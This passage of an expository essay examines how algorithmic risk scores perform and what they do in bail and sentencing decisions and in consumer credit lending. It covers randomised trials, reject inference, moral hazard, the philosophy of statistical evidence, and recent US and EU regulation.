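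An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on judges' decisions. Tentative evidence suggested that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The PSA did not substantially change racial differences in judges' decisions.

### Utah's rearrests and the price of cash bail

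The Utah researchers recorded whether police arrested or cited each person for a new offence that could lead to jail within two years.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Rearrested, PSA hidden | Rearrested, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, PSA recommends release | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Judge releases, PSA does not | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Judge sets cash bail, PSA recommends release | 14.0% | 14.8% |
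| Judge sets cash bail, PSA does not recommend release | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Judges set cash bail for people they thought riskier, so the higher rates after cash bail are not evidence that bail leads to crime. Only the comparison between the whole groups is randomised. With the two tables combined, the rearrest rate was about 16% with the PSA hidden and 17% with it shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

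The tables also show that judges who saw the PSA set cash bail for about 53 fewer people per 1,000 than judges who did not, but more people were released and then rearrested (about 30 per 1,000, compared with 22 when the PSA was hidden). In both groups, about 141 people per 1,000 were rearrested after cash bail.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful cash bail is compared with a rearrest. Call the harm of a rearrest after release 1, the harm of setting cash bail c, and the harm of a rearrest after cash bail d. The total harm of a way of deciding is then

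P(release and rearrest) + c × P(bail) + d × P(bail and rearrest)

Based on the figures above, giving judges the PSA in 1,000 cases adds about 8 to the first term, subtracts 53 × c from the second and leaves the third unchanged. Decisions made with the PSA therefore do less harm if c is greater than about 0.16. That means the PSA helped if setting cash bail for six or seven people does at least as much harm as one rearrest. This rough calculation ignores sampling error.

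Imai and colleagues do the full calculation for rearrests, violent rearrests and missed court dates. For many weights, they cannot tell from the data which way of deciding is better. The more heavily they penalise cash bail, the wider the range of other weights for which the PSA improves decisions. They also add a penalty for regret, chiefly for setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A small penalty favours the PSA, because judges who saw it were more lenient. The advantage levels off at higher penalties because their method also penalises releases more heavily when bail would have prevented the rearrest.

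A conventional risk score corresponds to setting d to zero, because it covers only what happens after release. In Utah this would mean ignoring roughly 141 of the 163 rearrests per 1,000 cases when the PSA was hidden. Imai and colleagues also searched for the best simple rule a court could adopt. How much that rule used bail could differ substantially depending on whether they counted bad outcomes after bail. For example, one set of weights that counted missed court dates after bail led to a rule with much less cash bail. Unlike the comparison between judges with and without the PSA, this search is valid only if the data include every confounder. That assumption is more plausible than usual here because the researchers had the same files as the judges.

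### Why judges depart from the score

Judges often depart from recommendations. *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected staff recommendations for release up to 66% of the time.

Judges may depart from a risk score because they know something about a defendant's risk that the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac tested this in Virginia by building a second risk model from age, offence and criminal history. Among people with the same official score and recommended sentence, those the second model rated riskier were as likely to be spared jail as the others. So the judges did not seem to be using the information in that model to correct the official score, although they might have known things that neither model included.

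Goals other than preventing crime explain more of judges' departures from the scores. Virginia judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to show leniency to defendants under 23 than to older people with the same score. They were also more lenient with women and the unemployed. Youth raises the risk score, but it is also a traditional reason for a lighter sentence because courts have long treated young people as less to blame. This explanation fits sentencing better than bail. Bail judges also frequently override recommendations, even though the law often limits them to considering the risk of misconduct before trial.

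Some judges do not trust the scores. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score, and 38% said they relied primarily on experience. One remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) connects this distrust with judges' concern for their own legitimacy, because a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can discredit the judge who relies on it. The same concern can also lead judges to use a score, as when a Virginia judge used a low one to justify a lenient sentence.

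### Weak tools or poor use

The review *Man and machine* concludes that risk assessment tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This could be because the tools add little to what judges already know, or because the tools are good but judges use them badly.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) leans towards the second explanation, arguing that courts have limited the potential of these tools by making them advisory. The New York studies support this view, since they suggest that many judges misjudge risk and that a good model could do better. The return to old habits in Kentucky also supports it. The racial difference in how Virginia judges excused high scores is hard to defend as a wise use of discretion.

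In Wisconsin, judges would not have done better by following the tool more closely, because it made more mistakes than they did. In Virginia, reoffending did not fall even among defendants whose judges responded most to the score. Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether jail had led to enough new crime to cancel out the benefit, but people near the cut-off who went to jail or prison reoffended less than those who did not, for up to seven years. Even under ideal conditions, their models explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both their score and the official one separated higher-risk from lower-risk groups.

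A judge may already know much of the information in a PSA score, because the facts behind it are often in the case file. The New York model was more complex and fitted to local cases, so its projected gains are weak evidence of what a short national checklist like the PSA would achieve.

The Wisconsin researchers tested the PSA's recommendations, which depend on the county's cut-offs as well as its rankings, so the result does not prove that the PSA ranks people badly. Suppose 20% of defendants would miss court and a tool ranks everyone perfectly. If the county recommends cash bail for the riskiest 36%, the recommendation is wrong for 16% of defendants. Moving the cut-off would correct that without changing the model or the judges' behaviour.

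A Virginia judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high risk score from jail may agree with the forecast and still think a jail sentence would be unjust. Researchers who count every such decision as a mistake assume that judges want only to prevent crime, so they will overestimate what a score could achieve. A state could require judges to follow the score, but it would then have to defend jailing more young people, and a more accurate forecast would not settle whether that is right.

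## Credit scores and the causes of default

If a purely predictive score works well anywhere, it should work in lending. Unlike a judge, a lender has one main goal, to get its money back with interest. It also learns within months whether a borrower is paying.

### From old loans to a three-digit number

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect monthly reports from tens of thousands of firms about what people borrow and repay. Their files cover roughly nine in ten adults in the United States. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two main American scores, FICO and VantageScore, come from these files. Modellers take people's files as they stood on some past date, look up who defaulted in the next 24 months, and fit a logistic regression to predict those defaults. "Default" usually means falling 90 days behind,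 after four payments in a row below the required minimum.

The features used in credit scores include missed payments, the amount owed, the share of credit limits in use, the age of the oldest account and recent applications for credit. Income is not included because the three major credit bureaus have not traditionally collected verified income data. American law forbids using race or sex.

The published score is a rescaled version of the model's log odds. Suppose that a lender uses this scale:

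score = 450 + 50 × log₂(odds of repaying)

A borrower with 8 to 1 odds of repaying scores 600, and each extra 50 points doubles the odds. When a score falls from 800 to 700, the chance of default rises from 0.8% to 3%, while a fall from 600 to 500 takes it from 11% to 33%. Many lenders also build their own models. A traditional scorecard is the same kind of regression, written as a list of points for each answer on the application form.

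More complex models predict somewhat better. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3, a recent version of the pretrained model TabPFN, had the highest average AUC, at 0.764. The best of the older methods, CatBoost, a version of boosted decision trees, reached 0.750. In a closer comparison of four methods, the difference between CatBoost and logistic regression was not statistically significant.

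The gap between simple and complex models depends on the data. On six large data sets in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, the AUC was 0.716 for logistic regression, 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until the default rate was 0.25%, CatBoost fell to 0.683, just below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 remained highest at 0.718. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network at one southern European lender with 20,000 applications. A large lender could reasonably pay for gains of that size.

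### Pricing loans without knowing why people default

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans of $1,000 each, borrows the money at 4% and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If 5% default, the lender needs $1,040,000 from the other 950 to break even, which requires an interest rate of about 9.5%. That rate is the same whichever 50 people default, and whether they default because of illness, divorce or carelessness.

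The lender does need an accurate estimate of the overall default rate. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, but it underestimated this rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. If 6.4% of the borrowers in the example default instead of 5%, the lender loses roughly $15,000. This error is easy to correct because, according to Baesens and colleagues, banks often use a model only to rank borrowers and set the expected default rate separately. According to Gibbs and colleagues, the ranking also stays fairly stable through booms and recessions. The lender can also spot problems from early missed payments, long before the 24 months are over. So a lender that keeps offering similar loans to similar people can manage without a theory of why borrowers default.

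Borrowers with the same credit score can need different treatment. Gibbs and colleagues point out that payment history does not distinguish people who fell behind because of a mass layoff from people who could have paid but chose not to. If both groups have a 20% chance of default, the lender can charge them the same interest rate. But postponing payments for six months might prevent many defaults among people who lost their jobs and only delay the losses on loans to the others.

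### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

A lender that wants to accept more people has to estimate whether applicants it now refuses would repay. Lenders call this reject inference, and it is another instance of the selective labels problem.

As with bail, the hardest cases are decisions that depended on information outside the file, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains. For example, if a loan officer refused applicants after worrying conversations, those applicants may be riskier than their records suggest.

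*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the people it accepted, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. If the bank had accepted everyone, the default rate would have been 1.7% if all the refused applicants had repaid and 61% if none had. The bank's records alone don't show where in that range the rate would have fallen.

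Statisticians try to narrow such ranges with a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but played no part in the decision to accept. If accepted and refused applicants differ on this fact but are alike in other recorded respects, the difference is a clue to how the refused applicants would have repaid, because the bank ignored the fact when choosing between them.

An earlier analysis of the German data, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address. The bank seemed to ignore this number, but it hardly predicted default, so the analysis could not estimate precisely how well the bank had identified bad risks. Its best estimate was that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone with the same file who would not. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

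None of the other 12 recorded characteristics was a usable replacement, and Bücker argues that this was to be expected. A bank builds its scorecard from whatever predicts default, so any characteristic informative enough to serve as a shadow variable has usually influenced the decision. Bücker proves this for a lender that accepts applicants based only on such a score and chance. The main exception is a characteristic that predicts default in a way the scorecard cannot represent. For example, if both the youngest and the oldest applicants were risky, a scorecard that allowed risk only to rise or fall steadily with age would miss the pattern.

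More data of the same kind would not help. Bücker found no usable shadow variable among 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club either. A lender could instead accept a random sample of the people it normally refuses and bear the cost of their defaults. Researchers can also look at refused applicants' other debts. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) did this for American mortgage applicants, using later payments on credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans. Among approved applicants, default on these debts was a good indicator of mortgage default. But a refused applicant who keeps up with a car loan might still have struggled with a mortgage, because the chance of default depends partly on the loan.

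### Riskier borrowers, heavier payments and weaker incentives

Borrowers who pay high interest rates tend to default more often than those who pay low ones. The lender may have charged them more because they were already riskier, or safer people may have turned the offer down. The high rate may also have made the instalments too large to pay, or weakened the borrowers' incentive to repay if keeping the lender's goodwill would only get them another expensive loan.

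A forecast of default can be equally accurate whether a high interest rate attracts riskier borrowers, makes instalments harder to pay or weakens the incentive to repay. But the cause affects what the lender should charge, because cutting an existing borrower's rate prevents some defaults in the last two cases and none in the first.

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) used an experiment in South Africa to separate some of these explanations. They worked with a company that made small loans, mostly for four months, to working people with little access to banks. It normally charged between 7.75% and 11.75% a month. In 2003 it sent letters to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records, each offering a randomly chosen rate, which could be as low as 3.25%. Of these customers, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan.

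In the experiment, 41% of borrowers were chosen at random to pay a lower interest rate than their letter had offered. A computer revealed this surprise only after the company had approved the loan and agreed its size and length. In a separate random draw, the company promised 47% of borrowers that they would keep their rate on any new loan for a year, as long as they stayed in good standing. They learned of the promise only after all the paperwork was complete.

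| Same for both groups | Different between groups | What a difference in default would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on the loan | Rate in the letter | The higher offer attracted worse risks |
| Rate in the letter | Rate on the loan | The higher rate made payment harder or weakened the incentive |
| Both rates | Promise of the same rate on later loans | The incentive to repay affects default |

The promise about later loans had the clearest effect, reducing three measures of default by 13% to 21% even though it left the current instalments unchanged. The average share of debt overdue fell by 1.9 percentage points from 9%, the share of months in arrears by 2.8 points from 22%, and the share of accounts sent for collection by 2.5 points from 12%.

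The interest rate actually charged had a weaker effect. Lowering the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the months in arrears by about 3%, but this was only marginally significant, and there was no clear effect on the other measures. People who had accepted a letter offering a higher rate defaulted slightly more on every measure, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

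Karlan and Zinman conclude that perhaps 13% to 21% of default was due to "moral hazard", the economists' term for borrowers' behaviour that the lender cannot observe and that depends on their incentives. These figures measure how much default this particular promise prevented, and a larger reward might have prevented more. Karlan and Zinman also acknowledge that they could not separate every way that loan terms affect repayment, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect of a high rate comes from larger instalments.

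The weak evidence that high interest rates attracted riskier borrowers may not apply to new customers. Everyone in the experiment had borrowed from the company within the previous two years and had a good repayment record, so the company had already screened out many risky borrowers. First-time borrowers normally defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers.

The lender learned that promising borrowers a discount on their next loan if they repaid the current one reduced default. It could not have learned this from a more accurate credit score, because the score would have been the same with or without the promise.

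### Mortgage models that failed when lenders changed

A default model can also fail because lenders, rather than borrowers, respond to new incentives. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, lenders became much more likely to sell such loans to investors, a practice called securitisation.

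Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of information. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, is easy to pass on and check. Soft information is what a loan officer learns from an interview or closer investigation, such as that the applicant may soon lose their job or that the valuation of the house looks inflated. Gathering soft information takes time, but a lender that keeps the loan has a reason to do it. If the lender plans to sell the loan, investors will base the price only on the hard information because they cannot verify the rest, so the lender earns nothing extra by screening carefully.

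Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have steady jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 20 have shaky jobs and a 50% chance. A careful lender interviews everyone, lends only to the first group and sees 4 defaults among 80 borrowers, or 5%. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews, lends to all 100 and sees 14 defaults, or 14%. A model fitted to the careful lender's records would still predict 5% for these borrowers. No applicant has become riskier, but the borrowers with this score now include people with shaky jobs.

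The evidence fits this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much else. Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and loans that were large relative to the value of the house, for whom soft information should matter most. They were smaller when borrowers had fully documented their jobs, income and assets.

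Falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors, because it already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model over a moving window of years and added the change in each state's house prices during the two years after the loan. When they used a model fitted to slightly older loans to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, the errors were close to zero on average.

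This is good evidence that the change in lending practice contributed to the failure, but it does not show exactly how much, since many other things changed in the mortgage market in those years. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones were poor. They present the case as an example of the Lucas critique. A regulator who uses such a model to set a bank's safety margin may be relying on a relationship that the bank has reason to undermine.

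Lenders' incentives also determine what data a score can use. Between 2013 and 2022, the share of American credit card accounts for which lenders reported customers' actual payments fell by 53 percentage points, according to *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025). No such fall occurred for other kinds of credit. Competitors had learned to use the payment data to find the most profitable card customers, so lenders stopped sharing it.

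### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

A model can learn little from the credit file of someone who has had only one credit card. Blattner and Nelson used the credit files of 50 million Americans to examine how much this matters. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of VantageScore was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter than for the rest.

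The contents of credit files explain much more of the gap in accuracy between groups than the fit of the model does. Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model suited the majority and fit everyone else badly. They built their own models with up to 219 features, fitted separate ones for each group, and gave smaller groups more weight in training, but the gaps hardly changed. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in the length and variety of credit histories, and in past defaults, accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income households may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

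An uninformative credit score can hurt good borrowers even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and half of a group has a risk of 4% while the other half has a risk of 20%. With a precise score, the lender accepts the first half. If their credit files contain too little information to tell the halves apart, everyone gets the group's average of 12%, and the lender refuses them all. Without the loan, they add no repayment history to their files, so the next lender has no more information to go on.

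Blattner and Nelson use a model of how mortgage lenders make decisions to estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that risk and noise follow bell curves. The finding that better algorithms barely help is more direct, and it suggests that lenders who want to close the gap should look for better data about people with little credit history.

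### Phones, shopping hours and what applicants learn

Alternative data, or information from outside the usual credit file, could fill some of these gaps. KeAi's *Integrating Credit and Debit Data for Enhanced Insights into Borrowing Behavior* (2025) reports that adding customers' debit transactions to their credit card data substantially improved predictions of who would fall behind on card payments. Everyday spending is obviously connected to someone's ability to pay, but other features that help prediction are connected to it much more loosely.

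In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. They predicted default from traces that any website can record, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. Customers with iPhones defaulted less often than those with Android phones, and people who ordered in the middle of the night defaulted more often than most. These traces alone gave an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the 0.683 of a credit bureau score, and the two combined gave 0.736.

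The phone presumably predicts repayment because iPhone owners tend to have more money. Giving an Android user an iPhone would not make them more likely to pay, and buying one on credit might make them less likely to. This does not matter as long as nobody chooses a phone to get credit. But suppose a shop has 500 customers with each type of phone, and 5 iPhone users and 10 Android users default. Then 100 of the Android users, including 5 of the defaulters, learn that the shop favours iPhone users and borrow iPhones to place their orders. Now 10 of 600 apparent iPhone users default (1.7%), compared with 5 of 400 apparent Android users (1.25%), so a model based on the earlier defaults would favour the riskier group.

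A correlation loses its predictive value faster when people can easily imitate borrowers who are likely to repay. For example, anyone can wait until the afternoon to place an order. Berg and colleagues note that other traces are harder to fake, because changing them costs money or requires people to change their habits. A record of regular payments over many years is even harder to fake.

The effect of such efforts also depends on whether the feature causes default. If heavy card debt makes default more likely, people who pay it off to improve their scores also become safer borrowers, and the score stays informative. If they only move the debt to a lender that does not report it, their scores improve without any fall in risk. Gibbs and colleagues quote an economist at the ratings company Moody's who suspects that scores have already changed their meaning because people work so hard to raise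 them, though they regard the question as under-explored. Keeping formulas secret slows any such shift, but it also prevents people from learning which changes would make them safer borrowers.

### What happens when a bad record disappears

*Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026) points out that landlords and some employers also use credit scores, so a credit record can itself affect a person's life. Comparing people with good and bad records cannot measure this effect, because whatever caused a person's bad record may also have caused them to lose a home or a job.

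A better comparison comes from the United States, where credit bureaus have to delete a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years and usually delete one that involved a repayment plan after seven. The person changes little between the week before the deletion and the week after, so a sudden change in how lenders treat them is probably an effect of the record.

David Musto (2004) found that people's credit scores jumped when a past bankruptcy disappeared from their credit reports, and that they soon got more credit cards with higher limits. Later, more of them defaulted than their new scores had implied. The bankruptcy record had therefore both restricted their borrowing and helped lenders judge their risk.

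Will Dobbie and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, linked bankruptcy records to tax data and found that the deletion increased borrowing considerably but had very small effects on employment and earnings. In Sweden, by contrast, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018) found that an additional year with a record of falling behind on debts reduced employment by three percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. They used a change in the law that made some of these records disappear sooner than others.

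The two results need not conflict. The Swedish study concerned pawnshop borrowers with recent missed payments, while the American one concerned bankruptcies at least seven years old, which employers may no longer care about. Dobbie and colleagues also found that, among otherwise similar people, a deleted bankruptcy record still strongly predicted trouble with later loans but did not predict job performance.

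## Whether a statistical link justifies treating someone worse

A bankruptcy record helps lenders predict trouble with later loans, but a particular person with one may still repay in full. A lender who refuses that person is relying on how other people with similar records behaved. Lenders do this every day, but courts are much more reluctant to do it when deciding whether someone broke the law.

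### The rodeo and the bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets. They sue one man, picked at random, for the price of admission. In a civil case the claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this man did not pay is 50.1%. Yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If he should, then so should each of the other 999 on the same evidence, and the organisers would collect from 499 people who had already paid.

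Massachusetts's highest court faced a similar case in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus had forced Betty Smith off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The court rejected her claim because the odds alone did not prove that the bus belonged to the company.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence must be causally connected, in an appropriate way, to the fact it is meant to prove. If a witness saw the man climb the fence, his climbing it explains why the witness says he did. The number of people who paid has no such connection to what this particular man did.

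David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a different test: whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If the man had paid, an honest witness would probably not have accused him, but the organisers' figures would still have been evidence against him.

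This difference remains even when the odds are better. Suppose a witness at the rodeo is right about 80% of the people there, whether or not they paid. The witness accuses about 401 of the 501 gatecrashers and 100 of the 499 people who paid, so an accusation has an 80% chance of being right. At a second rodeo with no witness, 800 of the 1,000 people did not pay, so a claim against anyone there also has an 80% chance of being right. A court that went by these odds would wrongly hold liable about 20% of the people who paid at the first rodeo and all of those who paid at the second.

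Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should care about incentives, not sensitivity for its own sake. If a court holds people liable whether or not they paid, it weakens their reason to pay.

A common reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that we trust a witness only because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. That seems correct, but it doesn't refute the incentive argument. The 20% and the 100% are both statistics, and the difference between them is a good reason to prefer the witness.

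### From past acts to forecasts

Neither account transfers easily to risk scores. A future arrest cannot have caused anything already in a person's file. Thomson also accepted evidence that helps to cause the fact, such as a motive, and evidence that shares a cause with it. But a barometer reading shares a cause with the storm, and moving house shares a cause with arrest if unstable income leads to both. Most useful features have a link of this kind, so a test that accepts common causes would exclude very few of them.

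Sensitivity has the opposite problem. If a man with a high score were not going to be rearrested, his score would probably have been just as high, because rearrest depends partly on things that happen after the scoring, such as whether he finds work or a patrol car passes. Nearly every forecast fails the test for this reason, including a doctor's prognosis and a judge's hunch, so a court that required sensitivity could act on almost none of them.

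The argument about incentives applies better here. Lowering a credit score for missed payments gives people a reason to pay on time, but lowering it for youth gives them no useful incentive because they cannot change their age. The argument therefore favours features that reflect a person's own conduct. It does not favour causes as such, since choosing a phone is also conduct but does not make anyone default.

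The kind of treatment also matters. A court that holds a man liable says that he did something wrong, but a lender who refuses him a loan does not accuse him of anything. That distinction is less reassuring to someone in jail. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, which was based on data about other people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they do not decide the sentence. It also required a written warning that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. The warning is accurate, but judges who draw on their experience of earlier defendants are also using information about other people.

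### What lawmakers asked about car insurance

American car insurers began using credit histories to set premiums in the 1990s. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, Barbara Kiviat (2019) used hearings and other public records to study how state lawmakers and regulators reacted. The officials largely accepted that credit histories predicted insurance claims, but they wanted to know why, since it was not obvious what a late credit card payment had to do with driving.

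Many policymakers were satisfied with the explanation that responsible people are careful with both their money and their cars. By this reasoning, drivers with poor credit pay more because of their own conduct. Policymakers objected when bad credit came from an illness, a divorce or a layoff. Many states let insurers keep using the scores but required or allowed exceptions for such "extraordinary life circumstances". Kiviat concludes that policymakers looked for causes in order to judge who deserved to pay more.

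The explanation based on responsibility is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. The records would also fit if people who are short of money put off repairing their brakes, or claim for a dented door that a richer driver would pay to fix, and neither of these would mean that the driver is careless.

Insurers can reply that a premium is a price, not a punishment. If people with poor credit make more claims and pay the same premium, other drivers cover the difference. An exception for illness may conflict with that principle, depending on how often the people it covers make claims. Suppose 900 drivers have poor credit, 300 of them because of illness, and 90 of the 900 (10%) make a claim. If the 300 make 18 claims (6%) and the other 600 make 72 (12%), an exception makes the prices more accurate. If both groups claim at 10%, the exception is a subsidy. A lawmaker who would grant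 it either way is deciding what people deserve, and evidence about claims cannot show that decision to be mistaken.

### The reasons a lender has to give

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an American lender must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal or how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

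Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that relies on a scoring system has to give as its reasons the factors that actually lowered the score, even if their connection with repaying a loan is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary also allows a lender to choose the main reasons in more than one way. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

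| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 116 |

The applicant's biggest gap is 10 points for time at the current address when compared with people who barely passed, but 18 points for payment history when compared with all applicants. The lender could properly give either as the main reason for the same refusal.

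Both reasons accurately describe the score but, like a measure of feature importance, neither shows what would make this person default. An applicant who reads "time at current address" may turn down a better-paid job in another city to stay at the same address for two more years. The score would rise, but the lower salary might make the loan harder to repay.

The duty is still valuable because it lets people find mistakes in their files and makes it harder for a lender to hide a refusal based on race. Applicants who want credit soon may care more about what would raise their score than about what causes default.

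### American law in late 2026

Lenders still have a duty to give reasons, but in the past year the federal government withdrew another check on them, known as disparate impact. Under this legal theory, a practice can be illegal discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, the official reading of Regulation B had included this theory since 1977. A practice that harmed one group more than others could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

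The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed that reading in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now covers a neutral-looking criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people because of a characteristic such as race.

Under the old test, a lender could defend a model by showing that it predicted default well, without showing that the model's features caused default. A challenger could respond with another model that predicted about as well and rejected fewer people from the group in question. Under the new rule, a program that finds a stand-in for race without anyone intending it to appears to fall outside the regulation.

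The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed with an announcement on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The agency's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that a racial gap at an institution may reflect differences that arose elsewhere, and that disparate-impact theory pushes firms into balancing outcomes by race. The FTC says it will still pursue intentional discrimination.

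The point about gaps is a sound warning against inferring cause from correlation. But the old test did not treat a gap as proof of discrimination, because the lender could show a business need. The FTC answers that this defence often gives little protection in practice, which is an objection to how agencies and courts applied the test.

Despite both agencies' actions, some disparate-impact claims remain possible. As NCLC points out, borrowers can still bring them over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision, and some states have their own laws. Courts might also reject the CFPB's reading of the credit act. Fair housing groups have sued in Washington to overturn the rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Lenders are also suing, over a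 disparate-impact rule that New Jersey adopted. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's complaint that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the replacement drops the earlier duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relies on disclosure instead. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a firm whose automated tool contributes to refusing someone a loan, a job or a home has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

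People in Colorado will also be able to correct wrong facts about themselves, but the act expressly excludes predictions and scores from this right. Someone could therefore use it to remove a debt that was never theirs, but not to dispute a forecast based on debts they really have.

The act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state has adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that, among other things, they set out when a firm may decline a request for human review.

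### Scores and profiling in the European Union

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the rules then apply to the agency.

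A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which then weighs her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

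This kind of explanation answers a what-if question, as Woodward's account of causal explanation requires, but only about the score. She could learn that a different address would have raised her score and still not know whether moving would make her more likely to pay her phone bill.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the rule in the rodeo case. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the act's introductory text, people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not solely on characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt or type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity.

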